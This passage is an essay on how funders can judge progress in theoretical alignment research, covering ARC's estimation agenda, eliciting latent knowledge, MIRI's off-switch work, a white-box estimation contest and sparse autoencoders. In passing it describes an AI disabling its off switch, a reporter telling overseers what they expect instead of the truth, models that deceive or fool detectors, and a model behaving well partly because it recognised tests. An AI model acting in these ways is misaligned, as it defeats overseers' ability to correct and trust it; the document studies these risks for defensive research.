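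The conjecture is stated precisely enough that people can say what would refute it and outsiders can contribute. Jacob Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, wrote that if circuits without matches turned out not to be rare, calling them an outrageous coincidence would make no sense and ARC would have to abandon the conjecture. He also limited what needs explaining. Ten bits can specify any of about a thousand possibilities, so if each has a 1% chance of happening, about ten will happen, and none of them needs an explanation. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, by an outsider, proves that under a plausible extra assumption the conjecture implies a much stronger version of itself.

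The conjecture is still a poor milestone for ARC's agenda. Nobody has set a date for settling it, and it bears on only one of the two bets Christiano described. A proof would support his belief that surprising computations have good explanations, but it would not show that anyone can find the advice.

### The matching sampling principle

Later in 2025, ARC adopted a goal that its researchers can test separately for each type of network. The goal is based on the matching sampling principle, which holds that a mechanistic estimate, given the right advice about a network's structure, should be at least as accurate as random sampling with the same amount of compute.

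The accuracy of sampling is easy to state. If someone runs a network on N random inputs and averages the outputs, then

expected squared error = (variance of the output) / N

For a network that outputs 1 on half its inputs and 0 on the rest, the variance is 0.25. Averaging 10,000 runs gives an expected squared error of 0.000025, or a typical error of half a percentage point. A mechanistic estimator has to match that accuracy in about the time those runs would take, and the same must hold for any other number of runs. ARC also limits the advice to roughly the length of the network's description.

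ARC's first attempt at a formal statement had a flaw, which it describes in the same post. The advice could contain the answer, and the estimator could read it out. ARC fixed this by giving the network a second input, the context, which is drawn at random. The advice can't depend on the context, so it has to describe the network.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but it illustrates the idea with an example. Suppose a crude analysis suggests that a network with 100 input bits outputs 0 on average, and then a hundred test runs all give 1. Sampling would give an average close to 1. A mechanistic estimator does not generalize from tested inputs to untested ones, so it counts only the hundred cases it has checked and returns 100/2^100, which is practically zero. If the network does always output 1, that estimate is badly wrong until someone explains why the network does so. ARC accepts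 this error because a deceptive model could behave well on every tested input and badly on the next.

ARC writes that its researchers have strong enough opinions about what counts as mechanistic for the principle to guide their work. Those opinions are less useful to a funder, because ARC would be judging whether it had met its own target.

Squared error is a poor measure of progress on rare events, the case ARC cares about most. *ARC's Outperforming Random Sampling Explained*, a guide for newcomers, warns that for extremely rare events a guess of zero is already very accurate in absolute terms. With a true rate of 10^-18 and a million runs, sampling has an expected squared error of about 10^-24. Always guessing zero has a squared error of 10^-36, so it beats sampling by a factor of 10^12 without looking at the network. An estimate of 2 × 10^-18 would be very useful to a developer, but it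 scores exactly the same as zero. The full principle rules out always guessing zero, because sampling does better with more than 10^18 runs, but no one could run a test that large. A milestone about rare events should measure the ratio between the estimate and the truth, because a developer needs to know whether training has cut the rate from one in a billion to one in a trillion, and those two rates are almost indistinguishable in squared error.

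Advice is no use for training if nobody can find it. ARC therefore has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain", in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside training and builds up the advice as the network learns. The algorithm may take about as long as the training itself, so the two together would use roughly twice as much computing, which ARC considers a small increase for avoiding a catastrophe. This version corresponds to Christiano's riskier bet, that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. A funder would learn more from success with this version than from success with the version that only requires the advice to exist.

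### What changed in 2026

By 2026 ARC's researchers were stating some parts of the plan more boldly and others more narrowly. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that ARC believes mechanistic estimates improve faster with more computing than the best empirical method does, on every problem. This is a stronger claim than saying mechanistic estimates match random sampling, since some empirical methods can be much better than random sampling.

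*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the Alignment Research Center's latest account of its agenda, is by a researcher speaking only for himself. His version of the principle is that for any type of network and any degree of precision, some mechanistic estimator at least matches sampling on average over random networks of that type. The 2025 version covered every possible setting of a network's weights and let the estimator use advice. He treats the advice as a separate ingredient of the plan, one of five that ARC needs.

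| Ingredient | State of the work in 2026, by his account |
|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimators | Working algorithms for some random networks; new lessons from each new type |
| Finding structure and turning it into advice | No non-trivial problem of this type that ARC fully understands |
| Inputs from the real world | A set of bounded technical questions, with very little time spent on them |
| Something to align to, such as a score for outcomes | The most neglected part; no tests for years |
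| Detecting good results that come about for the wrong reasons (optional) | No well-defined conjecture; mostly on the back burner |

The precise part of the plan is therefore about random networks, while trained networks, which might be dangerous, fall under the vaguer second ingredient. The researcher's best guess is that advice should be a form of compression, meaning a short description of a process that would produce the network. Unusual weights could then count as a typical product of that process, which would turn a worst case into an average one.

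He thinks ARC will have to watch the training process to find such descriptions. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody with limited computing power can learn anything from its code except what it outputs. If a network's algorithm were scrambled in this way, someone with only the finished weights could not find a description of it. Milestones for this ingredient should therefore let ARC observe the training run, and a method that passes them would be useful only to people to whom developers give access during training.

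For real-world inputs, he distinguishes between the model and the world. No one can deduce how often people ask a chatbot for homework help, so ARC has to learn that from samples. He sees no danger in this, because the world was not optimised to fool anyone, whereas training might have produced a model that fools people.

The fifth ingredient, mechanistic anomaly detection, is more important than its "optional" label suggests. In 2025, ARC planned to use it to handle a model smart enough to fool the catastrophe detector. The 2026 post describes it as a possible cure for deception and for cheating on tasks, but the researcher writes that he can't begin to articulate how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can. That obstacle would remain even if ARC fully reached its estimation goals, which limits how much success with estimators can help the agenda. If a funder thinks the other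 necessary ingredients have a 30% chance of coming together, no estimator, however good, can raise P(sound given hard) above 30%. The illustrative jump to 53% assumed that unsound agendas hardly ever beat the baseline on trained networks, but an agenda with excellent estimators and no way to handle a model that can fool the detector would beat the baseline and still be unsound.

ARC's successes so far hardly count as meeting milestones in the strict sense, whatever their mathematical merit. ARC announced its first estimators, including one for random networks, in the same post as the principle, so outsiders could not predict whether it would find them. In a talk called *Low probability estimation*, Hilton described how the team moved to random networks after earlier work on rare outputs of language models, a shift that took it further from the systems it hopes to make safe. ARC has since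 opened the random-network problem to outsiders through a contest.

The problems that ARC named but had not solved make better milestones. In 2025 it singled out random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step and so can develop interesting structure by chance much more easily. ARC thought that solving this case might be major progress on the whole principle. In 2026 the researcher wrote that good toy examples of structure would be a huge win and that "continued failure will be a huge red flag". He gave no date, so a funder could use Christiano's window of 6–12 months. If a sound agenda has a 70% chance of producing good examples by the middle of 2027 and an unsound one 25%, a funder who starts with a 10% estimate that the agenda is sound would move to 24% if the examples appear and 4% if they don't.

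### Surviving counterexamples

ARC's earlier work had no benchmark of this kind. Its method came from Christiano's 2021 post on research methodology. One party proposes an algorithm for training an AI system safely, and the other tries to describe a plausible case in which it would go wrong. If the other party finds one, the proposer must change or drop the algorithm, and the two start again. The method requires no experiments, and one researcher can play both parts.

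The Alignment Research Center wrote on its website that its researchers reject an algorithm if they can think of any plausible way it could eventually fail. It said this lets them rule out most algorithms on paper and get through many ideas quickly, but they may miss methods that work because of some feature of realistic models.

The fullest example is ARC's report *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK), from December 2021, on training a second system to report what the main one knows. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) illustrates the problem using a model that predicts camera footage to prevent bank robberies. If a burglar tampers with the camera, the model may predict footage in which everything looks fine, even though something inside it represents that the money is gone.

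The obvious way to train the reporter is to let it read the model's internal activity and reward it when its answers about the bank match what people know to be true. The counterexample is a reporter that works out what a person watching the footage would believe and says that. It scores just as well in training, where what people believe is true, but it says the money is safe when the burglar has fooled the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* makes the same point about chatbots, whose training gives them no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling people what they already believe.

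The proposer can then add a penalty for complicated reporters, hoping that translating the model's knowledge directly is simpler than simulating a person. The counterexample is a model that represents the world in such an alien way that a direct translation would be very long, while simulating a person would take no more than before. The report goes through further proposals, each of which has a case it can't handle.

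In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals for eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Under the rules in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, ARC could post a counterexample to a submitted idea, and later entries had to deal with that counterexample and all earlier ones. ARC reserved the final decision and admitted that the rules were not fully precise.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) judged 30 proposals from 25 people in the first round of its ELK contest and gave eight of them a total of $70,000, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners*. The largest prize, $20,000, went to Sam Marks. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, would have won $15,000 if he had not sat on ARC's board. By the end of the contest, ARC had received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

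More than a quarter of the entries won something, but none of them solved ELK. ARC later released a paper on formalising heuristic arguments, which it described as an open problem central to its approach to ELK. The number of prizes, like the number of papers, is weak evidence of progress, because ARC both ran the agenda and judged which ideas were interesting. The contest may have done more for recruitment, since Hilton was one of the winners.

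A proposal that nobody could break would have been worth much more. Suppose that a critic has a 50% chance of finding a flaw in a bad proposal, and that good proposals have no flaws. A bad proposal then survives five independent critics one time in 32, so a proposal that started with a 1% chance of being right would have a 24% chance after surviving all five. But critics who learned the subject from the same report will tend to overlook the same flaws. If they overlook exactly the same ones, five critics are no better than one, and survival raises the chance only to 2%. A funder who relies on this kind of milestone should therefore pay for critics from outside the group. ARC's contest had faults, but it did bring in outsiders.

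A proposal's failure to survive is much weaker evidence about progress than its survival, since ARC rejects a method over a story about how it could fail, even if that story may never happen in a real network. Sound agendas as well as unsound ones can also be expected to produce a long run of broken proposals in their early years, because a researcher who will find the answer after ten years has no surviving proposal after five.

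The visitor to ARC found ELK convincing as philosophy but had trouble turning it into experiments on current models. In 2025, ARC said it had previously had no benchmark for judging its progress or deciding whether a method was good enough.

### Solving an idealised version

MIRI's researchers had a different idea of progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in an email that progress in AI safety mainly looks like "progress in conceptual clarity". He wrote the email before Open Philanthropy's reviewers read MIRI's papers in 2016, and Soares (2016) published it as an appendix to *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*.

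His example was the off switch. An AI system that expects to achieve 100 units of its goal if it keeps running and none if someone switches it off has a reason to disable the switch. The researcher Stuart Armstrong proposed utility indifference: change the system's goals so that it expects the same value either way, for instance by crediting it with 100 units when someone presses the switch. It then gains nothing by interfering with the switch or by protecting it, so if repairs take even one unit of effort, it will let the switch break.

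Yudkowsky wrote that Armstrong's first proposal completely failed to work, but he still counted it as a lot of conceptual progress. In his account, people progress from joking that it might be dangerous to hold the off switch to recognising utility indifference as an open problem. Later they solve it for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power, and much later for whatever kind of AI system people are actually building. He thought much of the benefit to the world would come early, when graduate students who had seen Armstrong's idea knew better than to build a system without fixing its flaws.

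Soares described the middle of this path in his replies to the reviewers. MIRI's researchers mostly imagined trying to design an aligned system in theory, with a computer the size of Jupiter, and looked for obstacles they could not overcome even then. They did less working backwards from an imagined disaster. Soares granted that real systems will rely on heuristics, or rules of thumb, but argued that a heuristic probably won't work well if the ideal method it approximates doesn't work.

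A solution to an idealised version of the problem is a reasonable milestone to set in advance. It is sometimes easy to recognise because it comes with a definition and a proof, as MIRI's theory of logical induction did. Success is only modest evidence that the agenda is sound, though, since mathematicians solve many idealised problems whose solutions never have practical uses. For example, a sound agenda might have a 60% chance of solving its idealised problem within five years, and an unsound one a 30% chance. If the agenda initially has a 10% probability of being sound, success raises that to 18% and failure lowers it to 6%.

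It can also be hard to agree on what counts as a solution. One of MIRI's problems was how a system that reasons by proof could trust the successors it builds, since Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. A reviewer suggested an easier solution, in which each system has somewhat stronger axioms than the one it builds, allowing a chain of successors of any finite length. Soares replied that such approaches help in a sense but don't address the underlying problem, because MIRI was using the difficulty to learn about reasoning in general and had no plan to run such a system. He may well have been right, but a funder who had set "find a way for a system to trust its successors" as a milestone would not have known whether it had been met.

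Conceptual clarity in Yudkowsky's wider sense is an even weaker test. He wrote that when MIRI's solution to a problem looks hard, its researchers are "flailing around" in a confusing subject. In his view, solutions that will carry over to real systems should have simple cores, perhaps three paragraphs long, and a reviewer who has not spent years on the problem will think they could have come up with them. Reviewers would also be unimpressed by worthless work, so their reaction is little evidence either way. If a reviewer has a 90% chance of being unimpressed by a sound agenda and a 95% chance of being unimpressed by an unsound one, an unimpressed reviewer lowers a 10% estimate that the agenda is sound to 9.5%. Impressive mathematics would not help much either, since on this view it is a sign of confusion.

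Yudkowsky's account does make one claim that someone could check. If the benefit comes from getting more people past the stage of joking, we should see researchers outside MIRI take up the problems it poses and avoid the mistakes it describes. A funder can count these researchers, but adoption shows only that a problem is clear and interesting, not that it is the right one. Soares hoped that MIRI's mathematical intuitions would become easier to judge objectively once it had a track record of solving these problems or failing to.

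### Whether metrics mislead a young field

Some alignment researchers object to steering by metrics. They argue that a bad metric is worse than none because it leads people confidently in the wrong direction, and that a field that doesn't yet understand its subject will probably choose a bad one. If physicists after Galileo had picked a number and tried to raise it, they would have missed most of the discoveries that followed, because they could not have known which number mattered. The larger a scientific advance, the harder it is to predict which problems it will solve. On this view, it is healthy for young researchers to be unsure what to work on, and a good scientist's main skill is judging research without a score. Others add that a capable AI system may be working against its overseers, and would exploit the errors in their measurements.

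The main reply to critics of metrics is that a real insight should let someone do what nobody else can. In 1945 physicists showed that they understood the atom by producing a bigger explosion per gram than earlier physicists would have thought possible. Defenders of metrics agree that a bad one does harm, but say that any concrete problem carries the same danger, whether or not its result is a number. Researchers can also design the test after they have the insight, choosing a simplified problem that only someone with that insight could solve. When results are hard to verify, a field without agreed tests depends on the judgement of a few leading figures, who often have the most to lose if an agenda fails.

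Both sides are mostly talking about a whole field that optimises for one number. A milestone for a single grant does less damage, because its researchers propose it themselves and other groups can ignore it. The objection still partly applies. A team that knew its funding depended on squared error for rare events could do very well by guessing zero. ARC could also spend years successfully developing estimators for one kind of random network after another without making progress on the problem of structure in trained networks. The objection is stronger for a theory as far from application as agent foundations, since a numerical target would probably have little to do with the understanding its researchers want. Idealised problems with agreed conditions for a solution would suit it better.

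Researchers are sometimes right to abandon a milestone. If a funder had held ARC to its first statement of the matching sampling principle, ARC could have met it by writing the answer into the advice. A funder can accept a replacement when the researchers explain what was wrong with the old target, name the new one before they have reached it, and can persuade a sceptic that an unsound agenda would be less likely to reach it. ARC's change from ELK to matching sampling meets the first condition, since ARC said it had lacked a benchmark. The estimators it announced alongside the principle do not meet the second condition, but its open problems about structure do.

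## What toy-model results can show

ARC's open problems about structure concern toy models, which are simplified mathematical or trained systems that researchers study because real ones are too complex. Most results that a theory group can reach within a few years also concern toy models. A funder will therefore see successes and failures in toy models long before anyone tries the method on a system that matters.

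Failure on a toy model is usually stronger evidence than success. The toy is normally easier than the real system, so a method that will one day work on the real system should work on the toy, but a method that never will may work on the toy too. Suppose, for illustration, that a funder gives an agenda a 10% chance of being sound, and that its method passes a toy test 95% of the time if the agenda is sound and 60% of the time if it isn't. A pass raises the funder's estimate to 15%, and a failure lowers it to 1.4%.

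The asymmetry disappears if the toy model isn't easier for the method than the real system. Some tools rely on features that only real systems have. For example, a tool for finding the concepts a network has learned would find nothing in a network with random weights, but that wouldn't count against the tool. Researchers should therefore say before the test whether their method ought to work on the toy model. If they decide afterwards, they can dismiss any failure by calling the toy model unrealistic, even though it was just as unrealistic when they chose it.

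A success counts for more once something links the toy to the real system. For neural networks, four links matter most:

- **Size.** A method may be affordable for a thousand weights and impossible for a trillion.
- **Depth.** Small errors in one layer can grow as they pass through the layers after it.
- **Training.** Random weights lack the coordination that training produces, and a hidden plan would be coordination of this kind.
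- **Data.** A formula can describe random numbers, but nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot.

### ARC's estimators for wide random networks

ARC's most developed toy result is about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the plainest kind of neural network. Each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n table of weights and then, in the usual version, replaces every negative result with zero. The network's width is n, and its depth, L, is the number of hidden layers. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies networks whose weights are drawn at random and then fixed, and estimates a network's average output over random inputs from a bell curve. The estimator receives the weights of one particular network, so it has to analyse that network and can't rely on what random networks do on average.

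The baseline is random sampling, and Wu and colleagues scaled the squared error so that N random runs always have an error of 1/N. An estimator with a scaled error of one in a million is therefore as accurate as a million runs.

Their method, cumulant propagation, starts from the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running any inputs through the network. The simplest version tracks every neuron's mean, and the next also tracks the covariance of every pair of neurons. Higher versions add cumulants of three or more neurons, which measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The researchers choose the highest order to track, K, and drop everything beyond it. In a wide network the dropped terms are small, because each neuron adds up many nearly independent contributions.

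For a fixed depth, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K as the network's width n grows. With K = 2, the calculation takes about as much compute as n runs but is about as accurate as n² runs. At a width of 256, ignoring constants that depend on depth, it gives the accuracy of roughly 65,000 runs for the compute of roughly 256. Wu and colleagues proved their results only for polynomial activation functions. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, is not a polynomial, so the evidence for it comes from experiments.

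Those experiments compared the estimates for each network with the average of about 17 billion runs. With a width of 256 and two hidden layers, the best estimators beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for the same amount of computing. With four hidden layers, the factor was between 10 and 100. With eight, the versions that tracked fourth-order cumulants began to do worse than sampling. Sampling that spreads the inputs more evenly improved on plain sampling by a factor of between 1 and 10.

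The theory also predicted that two corrections, one of them for cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once, were essential. That could have turned out to be false, but when the researchers removed both, the error stopped shrinking as width increased. A successful prediction like this is better evidence that they understand the toy model than a good score alone.

They conjecture that the error is at most

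c_K × (L/n)^K

where c_K depends only on K. Going from four layers to 32 at the same width would multiply this bound by 64 for K = 2 and by 512 for K = 3, while the error of sampling doesn't grow with depth at all. They believe that some method without sampling can avoid this growth, but they haven't found one.

The researchers also tested their estimator on rare events. They changed the last step of a four-layer network so that it output 1 only when a number exceeded 3, and they measured error relative to the true probability. With about as much computing as 5,695 runs, the estimator had a typical error under 30% even for events about 100 times too rare for that many runs to detect. It beat every baseline they tried until the events were nearly 10,000 times too rare. This is a better test than the headline comparison because the error is relative.

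| Link | Networks in the paper | A modern language model |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 256 neurons per layer | Thousands per layer |
| Depth | Clear wins at 2 and 4 hidden layers, trouble at 8 | Usually dozens of layers |
| Training | Random weights | Trained weights |
| Data | Random numbers from a known formula | Text written by people |

The toy networks' small size is less of a worry because the method gets better as networks get wider. Depth may be less of a worry too, since the conjecture depends on the ratio of depth to width. OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) had 96 layers and a width of 12,288, a ratio of 1 to 128. That is half the ratio of the four-layer networks on which ARC's estimators did well, which was 1 to 64. But GPT-3's layers do much more than those of an MLP, and nobody has shown that the formula applies to them.

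The training link is the weakest. Wu and colleagues tested it once, by using their estimates to train a small network to copy a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest that their estimates are reliable only for random networks, and the copying network stops being random as it learns. But that network was also only eight neurons wide, and their method does badly on narrow networks, so the experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. They note that Fischer and colleagues had already trained small networks on images of handwritten digits in 2022, using the K = 2 version of a similar method. This is some evidence that the approach works with trained weights and real data, but only at low precision.

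### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In May 2026 ARC opened the random-network problem to everyone in a contest run with the competition company AIcrowd. ARC wrote that its methods "break down as the depth grows" and that it was very confident others could improve them significantly. Entrants could use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. It also encouraged entrants to use language models, because it wanted to see how much progress the models could make on a problem with a clear score.

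Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random MLP and a compute budget, and estimates the average output of every neuron. The score, which entrants try to make as low as possible, depends on the last layer:

score = squared error × max(0.1, computing used / budget)

The floor of 0.1 comes from AIcrowd's *Problem Setup*, a guide for entrants, and the Phase 1 write-ups also use it, but the contest's main page on AIcrowd gives 0.5. Without a floor, an entrant could win with a very inaccurate guess that takes very little compute. If an entry exceeds the budget on a network, its prediction for that network is set to zero and it gets no discount.

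Under this rule, plain sampling scores the same however many runs it uses, as long as it uses at least a tenth of the budget, because halving the runs halves the compute but doubles the error. Entrants who sample can therefore improve only by getting more information from each run or using less compute per run.

| Round | Width and hidden layers | Budget in operations | Prizes | Dates in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
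| Warm-up | 256 and 8 | 6.8 × 10^10 | None announced | Opened 28 May |
| Phase 1 | 256 and 32 | 2.72 × 10^11 | $50,000 | Opened 18 June, over by mid-August |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 and 16 | 2.2 × 10^12 | $100,000 | Closes 17 October |

In all three rounds, the budget was enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) described the fourfold increase in depth as "the jump that defines Phase 1". The increase also moved the challenge into the range of depths where ARC's own estimators do worst.

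ARC's approach lost Phase 1. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best-performing methods tended to be variations of sampling. The organisers had not yet announced the official results because they were still re-running the entries on new networks.

### What the leading entries used

The best-documented entries combined carefully chosen sample points with some information from the weights. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator for Mean Activations*, by an entrant using the name skibidi toilet (2026), explains one of them in detail. Doubling the input to these networks doubles the output, so the program can average over the input's length with an exact formula and only has to sample its direction. It uses 66,048 directions spread almost perfectly evenly instead of random ones.

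None of that depends on the particular network, but other parts of the program do use its weights. The program calculates the exact averages for the first layer and the exact variances going into the second, and corrects the samples to match them. It then does 1,344 trial runs to find neurons that almost always output zero, and leaves most of them out of the main calculation.

By the entrant's measurements, choosing directions well made each run 2.3 times as informative as a random one. The score would have been 38% worse if no neurons had been left out. Storing numbers in a shorter format halved the counted computation, which helped more than all the algorithmic refinements after the first version. So knowledge of the network helped, but mostly by making sampling more efficient, and some of the gain came from how the contest counts operations.

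The program scored 1.07 × 10^-7 on 100 new networks. Plain sampling scored about 6.5 × 10^-7 on the public networks. The same entrant ran ARC's method on networks of the same shape as the contest's. With K = 2, it used less than 1% of the budget, but its score would have been about 60 times worse than the entrant's. With K = 3, it used three times the whole budget and had an error 28 times as large.

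skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, used nearly the same set of directions, called it "network-independent", and beat plain sampling by a factor of 4.2. Several teams arrived at this set separately, according to another entrant's survey of the public write-ups, *A technique census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026, updated 18 August). One of them, Team Puffi, estimated the state of the network at the ninth layer from the weights and used the result to correct its samples. This cut its final error by 17.6% and helped on 34 of 50 networks.

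Four teams first tried to predict the answer by calculating from the weights, then found the calculation more useful as an aid to sampling. This is some evidence for ARC's view that the weights contain information that sampling doesn't use. It is also evidence that nobody yet knows how to get the answer from that information alone for deep, fairly narrow random networks.

The survey covers only methods that their inventors chose to publish. One entrant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than his own, nearly all without a write-up. AIcrowd's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* also allowed entrants to email their write-ups privately. For the undocumented entries, a funder has to rely on the organisers' statement that sampling did best.

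### Overfitting to the public networks

The public leaderboard used 50 fixed networks, so an entrant could tune a program to those networks without finding a better method. One entrant, in the forum thread *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, pointed to a submission that used exactly the same amount of compute on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones. He thought this was very unlikely to happen by chance.

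An organiser replied that the public scores would not decide any prizes. Each team could choose two submissions, and AIcrowd would run them on newly generated networks. By 18 August, according to jamesrahenry, a final rescoring had removed the two best public scores, which were far beyond what any published technique could explain. Nobody outside knows how they were obtained.

Honest entries also score better on the public networks than on new ones. Skibidi toilet scored 8.6 × 10^-8 on the public networks and 1.07 × 10^-7 on new ones, which is about a quarter worse. Another entrant calculated that only about 0.2% of random sets of 50 networks would be as easy as the public set. A funder should therefore wait for the results on new networks before drawing conclusions from small differences in rank. The gap between sampling and ARC's method is much too large for the choice of networks to matter.

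Overfitting is a particular risk when a research group sets its own toy problem, because the group can try many versions of a method on the same few examples and report the best one. ARC deserves credit for giving the test to outsiders who could win money by beating its method, and for setting rules to distinguish luck from skill.

### What a win would show

ARC's matching sampling principle requires a mechanistic estimator only to match plain random sampling. The best published Phase 1 attempt at depth 32, a second program from Team Puffi that used no sampling, came fairly close. It added a compressed version of the fourth-order terms to ARC's K = 3 method. Its error was 77% lower than that of plain K = 3 and 48% lower than that of K = 4, using about 1/200 of the compute that K = 4 needs. Its score was 1.65 × 10^-6, about 2.6 times worse than plain sampling with equal compute.

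On the same networks, the method's error was 7.94 times that of the best alternative, sampling with well-chosen directions. This comparison is relevant to Christiano's stronger claim, which is about the best empirical method.

Phase 1 doesn't refute either claim, because both are about what some algorithm could do, and a contest tests only the algorithms that people thought of in one summer. But a funder can count it as evidence against the claim that good mechanistic estimators are easy to find. ARC had said beforehand that its current methods fail at depth, so their failure was expected. But if ARC's confidence was justified, it is surprising that prize money and hundreds of submissions didn't produce a published mechanistic method that even matched plain sampling.

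Another entrant replaced parts of a running estimator with their true values to see how well a method could do if it got those parts exactly right. With exact means and covariances at every layer, the score was 5.5 × 10^-8, not much better than the best published sampling entries. Adding each neuron's exact skewness and tail weight lowered it to about 8 × 10^-9. This suggests that mechanistic methods could still beat sampling by a wide margin in these networks, but only by tracking more than means and covariances.

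The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower, with the stated aim of making methods like ARC's more competitive. The new networks have a depth-to-width ratio of 1 to 64, the same as the four-layer networks on which Wu and colleagues beat plain sampling by a factor of 10 to 100. A win for a mechanistic method on the new networks would mostly confirm what they had already shown. If a sound agenda had an 80% chance of such a win and an unsound one 60%, a win would raise a 10% estimate that the agenda is sound to 13%. A loss would lower it to about 5%, because ARC's method ought to work on these networks.

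A win in much deeper networks would be more informative because it would show that someone had overcome the method's known weakness, but it would not address the other parts of ARC's plan.

### From random networks to trained ones

ARC runs this contest on random networks because it thinks good white-box methods for trained networks are hard to design "even for tiny models". It is betting that it can then work out how to adapt the methods after each step of training. Developers also start training from random weights, so the estimator could begin with a real network's initial weights and would follow the network as it changed.

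Wu and colleagues describe one way this might work. Mathematicians often split a complicated object into a structured part and a part that behaves as if it were random. An estimator might split trained weights the same way, into a structured part that training has selected and a random remainder that cumulant propagation could handle. The paper leaves the details to future work and has no result for this approach yet.

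Wu and colleagues also conjecture more broadly that a mechanistic method can match any other way of estimating something about a network, given enough information about how the network came to be. If so, someone could predict how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning about the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of each network's strategy. Random networks have no strategies, so success with them provides very little support for this part of the conjecture.

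ARC's closest step towards real networks is AlgZoo, a collection of small trained models that it released in early 2026. ARC trained the models, which have between 8 and 1,408 weights, on simple tasks with exact answers, such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. It wants to explain each model well enough to estimate the model's accuracy without running it on samples.

The largest trained toy model that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC put a lot of work into one with 432 weights and failed to understand it fully. Yet its estimators beat sampling on four-layer random networks with about 330,000 weights. Size is therefore a poor guide to how hard a toy model is to explain, since a trained network with a few hundred weights can be harder to explain than a random one hundreds of times larger.

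AlgZoo's models are trained, as language models are, but they are tiny and take numbers as input rather than text. They still give a funder better milestones than another kind of random network would. An unsound agenda would be unlikely to produce a method that explains the model with 432 weights and then works on others its inventors had never studied. Failure would also be informative, because any method that will ever work on a language model should be able to handle a few hundred weights.

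### A toy result that researchers did test on useful tasks

Sparse autoencoders are the best recent example of a method that grew out of a toy result, scaled up to real models and then had to prove that it was useful. The toy dates from 2022, when Nelson Elhage and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Toy Models of Superposition*. They trained small networks to squeeze a list of features into fewer dimensions than there were features, and then to reconstruct the list:

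output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features, W is the table of weights that compresses it, and b is an adjustable shift for each feature. A network can store two features perfectly in two dimensions by giving each its own direction. When features were sparse (each usually absent), the trained networks stored more than two. For example, the directions of five features in two dimensions could point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

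The geometry explains why this works. Suppose one feature has the value 1 and the rest are 0. Its two neighbours in the pentagon then receive a false signal of about 0.31 each, and the other two receive −0.81. A shift of −0.31 cancels the positive false signals, and ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, so only the correct feature remains. But if two features that aren't neighbours occur together, both vanish from the output and the one between them appears instead. The packing is useful only if such pairs rarely occur together.

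The researchers called this packing superposition. It offered an explanation for a well-known nuisance in real networks, where single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. It also suggested a remedy. If a network stores many sparse features as overlapping directions, an algorithm could search for a large set of directions such that only a few are needed to rebuild the network's internal activity at any moment. A sparse autoencoder does this by minimising

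(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

A larger λ makes it use fewer features at a time.

In 2023 Anthropic's researchers used the method on a one-layer language model, and in 2024 on Claude 3 Sonnet, a publicly released model. They found interpretable features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened that feature, the model kept bringing up the bridge. The method had now passed all four links, since it worked on a large, deep, trained network that was processing ordinary text.

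Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in the method, then tested whether it helped with the practical task of detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request absent from the training examples. The team compared probes built on the autoencoders' features with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the network's internal activity, fitted to labelled examples. In March 2025 the team reported that the linear probe had done almost perfectly, while the autoencoder probes had done distinctly worse on unfamiliar kinds of request. Training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. These results led the team to give the method lower priority.

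Sparse autoencoders failed to do better than the simplest existing tool on a practical task, but this doesn't refute the toy model of superposition. Networks may well store features in superposition, and sparse autoencoders may recover many of them. Outperforming existing tools is a fifth step in the argument, and the first four can all hold without it.

Later work suggests that the task mattered. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering unknown concepts but much less useful for acting on known ones. Google DeepMind's team knew what it was looking for and had labelled examples, which is the situation that best suits a linear probe. In September 2025 Anthropic used sparse autoencoder features to audit Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Among the features that had grown stronger during training, its researchers found some related to fake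 or suspicious situations. When they suppressed such features, the model sometimes behaved worse, which suggested that it had been behaving well partly because it recognised the tests.

The same method can lose to a simple baseline on one useful task and contribute something on another. The first serious negative result came two and a half years after the toy-model result. In that time, a funder who counted interpretable features would have seen steady progress but learned little about whether the features were useful.

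ARC could run the equivalent test before its theory is complete. Its estimators are supposed to predict rare outputs better than sampling does, and Hilton's earlier work on rare outputs of language models already provides a task for testing this. The test would compare the estimators with the best available sampling method, since Phase 1 showed how far plain sampling falls short of it.

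## Expert review of research that few can assess

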